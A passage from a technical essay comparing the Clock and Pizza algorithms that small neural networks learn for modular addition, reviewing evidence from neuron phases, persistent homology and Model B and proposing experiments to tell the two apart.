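cos(u + φL) + cos(v + φR) = cos φL cos u − sin φL sin u + cos φR cos v − sin φR sin v.

Every neuron in a frequency cluster is therefore a weighted sum of the same four numbers, cos u, sin u, cos v and sin v. As a and b vary, these four numbers trace a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for each input.

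If φL and φR are the same phase φ in every neuron, the input simplifies to

cos φ (cos u + cos v) − sin φ (sin u + sin v).

When the phases are equal, only the two coordinates of the summed embeddings matter, and the points fill the disc of the Pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that equal phases give this disc and that independent phases give the torus.

On the clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both map to the point (0, 0) in the disc. On the torus they are at (0.87, 0.50, −0.87, −0.50) and (0.50, 0.87, −0.50, −0.87), so a later layer can distinguish them. We project the torus onto the disc by adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth.

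They also observe that the Clock's circle, (cos(u+v), sin(u+v)), cannot occur under these conditions. We can check this with four sums on a clock face. If a neuron's input is a function of a plus a function of b, its values for 0 + 0 and 6 + 6 must add up to the same total as its values for 0 + 6 and 6 + 0. But cos(u+v) is 1 for the first two sums and −1 for the other two, so the totals are 2 and −2.

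The check doesn't use the phases. The Clock is impossible here because simple neurons, by definition, receive no products of a and b. The theorem therefore can't show that attention heads don't multiply. Whether they do depends on whether trained neurons are simple, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves report that some first-layer neurons in networks with trainable attention also receive a wave in a + b.

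The two cases also don't cover every arrangement of phases. If φR is φL plus a quarter turn in every neuron, the phases are unequal, but the points still fill a disc. This is the version of Pizza that rotates one input circle. When the phase differences are small and scattered, the points form a flattened torus. A neuron whose phases differ by Δ has a fraction cos²(Δ/2) of its variance in the disc's two dimensions and the rest in two others.

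Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all designs approximate one map from the torus to the circle, through different intermediate shapes. In coordinates, the map is

(x1, x2, x3, x4) → (x1x3 − x2x4, x1x4 + x2x3),

the textbook identities for adding angles. But any network that starts from circles and gets every sum right must approximate this map in some way, so agreement on the map is close to agreement on the task. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) starts from the same map and confirms that efficient attacks on such networks target the Fourier features they use, which we would expect of both Clocks and Pizzas.

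The size of the attack could distinguish Clock from Pizza. On one ideal Clock circle, the smallest change to E_a that shifts the answer to its neighbour is the same size for every input pair. On a Pizza circle, it is proportional to the Pizza factor, so it falls to half its maximum when the inputs are a third of a circle apart.

### Where the neurons are most active

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured phases in 703 trained networks of each of their four designs. For each hidden neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) at which it is most active and computed the centre of its activity over all pairs. If a simple neuron has equal phases, both points lie on the line a = b.

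Neurons in MLPs that add their inputs lay exactly on the line. Those in constant-attention networks were slightly off it, those in trainable-attention networks a little further off, and those in concatenating MLPs were spread widely. The maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions, puts the two attention designs closest together:

| Designs compared | Most active pair | Centre of activity |
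|---|---|---|
| Constant and trainable attention, figure caption | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Constant and trainable attention, appendix | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Added inputs and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Added inputs and trainable attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Concatenated inputs and constant attention | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Concatenated inputs and trainable attention | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Added and concatenated inputs | 0.289 | 0.261 |

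The figure caption and the appendix give different distances for the same comparison, without explanation. The appendix's value for the most active pair is 43% higher. It comes from a random sample of 20,000 points per design, so some of the gap may be due to different samples. Even with the larger values, the two attention designs are much closer to each other than to any other design, so the discrepancy does not affect the ranking.

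These results are good evidence that the networks are not made of ideal Clock neurons. The input to an ideal Clock neuron is cos(w_k(a+b) + φ), which is the same for all 59 pairs with a given sum. Only one of those pairs has a = b, so the recorded pairs would be scattered far from the line a = b.

But the method can't detect a neuron that receives both kinds of wave. Suppose a neuron's input is

cos(u + φ) + cos(v + φ) + γ cos(u + v + 2φ).

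All three cosines peak when u and v both equal −φ, so the most active pair lies on the line however large γ is. Swapping a and b leaves the input unchanged, so the centre of activity is on the line too. To measure how much multiplication attention does, we would fit waves in a, b and a + b to each neuron's input and report the share of variance in the a + b wave, for every frequency in all 703 networks.

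### Counting holes

For deeper networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treated the 3,481 input pairs as points in a space with one dimension per neuron in a cluster, and computed the Betti numbers of the shape these points form. Betti numbers count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities, in that order, so a disc has (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). They used persistent homology, which links points over longer and longer distances and counts the pieces, loops and cavities that last over a wide range of distances.

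The experiment used 100 networks of each design with one, two and three layers. In the first layer, MLPs that add the two input embeddings and both kinds of transformer mostly formed discs, while MLPs that concatenate the embeddings formed a torus. From the second layer on, the adding MLPs and the transformers formed discs or circles, while the concatenating MLPs went straight from the torus to a circle. The two kinds of transformer gave nearly identical results, except that those with trainable attention formed fewer discs before reaching the circle.

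Hole counts don't measure the property that separates the two algorithms. The outputs of one cluster form a thin ring in an ideal Clock and a wide ring in an ideal Pizza, where each point's distance from the centre equals the Pizza factor. At p = 59 the hole in the wide ring has a radius of only 0.027, and persistent homology has trouble finding holes that small. Some clusters appeared as discs at the logits, but in every case the researchers checked by hand, the method had missed a small hole.

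A ring with inner radius 0.3 and outer radius 1 has the same Betti numbers as one with inner radius 0.95 and outer radius 1, although the correct logit varies greatly with a − b in the first and hardly at all in the second. The ratio of inner to outer radius would be more informative, and researchers could compute it from the same points.

### Model B's missing Pizza pattern

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the nearly identical discs in Models A and B themselves, the Pizza and Clock networks. In each model, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in a cluster's inputs (frequency 17 in A, 21 in B). In a concatenating MLP, four components each explained about 25%, as expected if the phases are independent. If Model B's neurons are simple and their phase differences scatter around zero, the differences must typically be below about 11.5 degrees, or two steps on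 the circle, for two components to explain more than 99% of the variance.

This is the most direct challenge to the 2023 labels. However, a network that receives the disc and doubles its angles should have the Pizza factor in its logits, whereas Model B's distance irrelevance is 0.85 and its isolated circles show no dependence on a − b.

None of the papers explains this. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues offer two reasons why scores vary so much among trainable-attention networks, but do not test either on Model B. McCracken and colleagues show that the clusters in a Clock network, much like those in Model A, raise the logits of approximate cosets around the answer, as both formulas predict.

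Model B's other circles, including any accompanying pizzas, are unlikely to be masking the factor, because the pattern still didn't appear when Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle by deleting the rest. Unequal phases would also have too little effect to explain the missing pattern, since typical differences of 11.5 degrees would raise the factor for exactly opposite inputs from 0 to at most 0.1.

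That leaves products from the attention heads, which would also help explain Model B's low gradient symmetricity. These products could exist alongside the disc in several ways. A head's output for one circle stays in a plane whatever its attention weights are, so two components can explain nearly all the variance even if the head computes products. Products could also bypass the neurons, because the skip connection around the MLP carries the attention output to the logits. Yip and colleagues found that this connection matters little in constant-attention networks, but those networks have no products for it to carry. Frequency 21 may also be unusual. In the network trained modulo 113, attention supplied products at only two of the five key frequencies.

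A few runs of Model B would test these possibilities. For each frequency, we would compute the strength of its cosine in the logits at every difference a − b, first in the intact network and then with all attention weights fixed at ½. If the Pizza's curve appears only with fixed weights, the products obscured it in the intact network. Repeating the measurement without the skip connection would show whether the products reach the logits through it.

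### Different training settings

The networks behind the phase and hole counts differ from the 2023 networks in MLP size, as well as in optimizer, batch size and training data. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues list 1,024 hidden neurons for all their models, twice as many as Model B has, with embeddings of the same width. However, an appendix gives 512 for the networks in one of the phase comparisons. Zhong and colleagues think wider networks need stronger attention to become Clocks because their linear layers are more capable. If they are right, a larger MLP could make the new trainable-attention networks more like Pizzas than Model B is.

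McCracken and colleagues partly answer this objection, since plain cosines fit the first layer well across their whole grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten random seeds for each combination. But they always used Adam, so the grid does not include the 2023 settings.

The direct test is to train several hundred trainable-attention networks with the 2023 settings and measure the wave in a + b in their neurons. Changing one setting at a time would show which settings matter. Zhong and colleagues used 226 GPU-days for their whole project and expected a replication to take much less.

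### What counts as the same algorithm

McCracken and colleagues discuss the dispute using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the method it uses, and the implementational level describes how it physically carries out that method. They describe the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as a solution at the computational level. Zhong and colleagues' labels concern how the network finds the answer, so a network can follow the shared template and still be a Clock or a Pizza.

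The answer therefore depends on what we compare:

| What we compare | Ideal Clock and ideal Pizza | Models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at p = 59 | Same | Same |
| Use of a few circles to single out the answer | Same | Same |
| Shape of the inputs to one frequency cluster | Circle and disc | Disc and disc, at the frequencies examined |
| Dependence of the correct logit on a − b | None and complete | Strong in A, weak in B |
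| Multiplication in the attention layer | Yes and no | Impossible in A, likely in B but unmeasured |

Clock and Pizza, as defined, are different algorithms under any description more detailed than the template. Models A and B are harder to classify. Their logits differ as the labels predict, but the inputs to their neurons look alike where anyone has compared them. Model B is best described as a network whose output differs from a Pizza's but whose internal computation has not been shown to match an ideal Clock's.

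Disagreements of this kind also arise for much simpler tasks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subnetworks that reproduce its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network's activations.

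They call two explanations incompatible only if both aim to explain the same thing and simplify it in the same way. By that standard, "both networks follow the template" and "A is a Pizza and B is a Clock" are compatible, because they describe the networks at different levels. The claims that Model B's attention multiplies and that its neurons receive only plain cosines are at the same level, and they conflict. Measurements can decide between the competing accounts more easily for modular addition than for XOR, because the accounts of modular addition predict different logits and neuron inputs.

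Differences in structure are weak evidence on their own that networks use different algorithms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits, sets of connections that suffice for a task, from five Pythia language models that were copying a token from earlier in the text. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but each worked about as well on the other kind of token, and swapping internal activations between the two kinds of input did no damage. To check that their tests could detect a difference, they also trained small transformers on a task with two separate rules, and the tests found different computations in those models.

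We could do something similar for modular addition by connecting one network's attention layer to the other's MLP. For each frequency, we would relabel the input numbers so that the two frequencies match, then train a linear map to translate the attention output. If the networks compute the same thing at that stage, the combined network should still add correctly.

An ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza would fail this test. For 8 + 6 on the clock face, the Clock's attention layer gives a point at 2 o'clock, and the Pizza's MLP would double its angle to 4 o'clock. In the reverse connection, the Pizza's attention layer gives the midpoint at 7 o'clock, and the Clock's MLP would leave it there. No linear map can correct these errors, since none can halve or double every angle on a circle. Connecting two constant-attention networks would show how well the test works when the algorithms match, and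 connecting one of them to a hand-built Clock would show whether the test detects a real difference.
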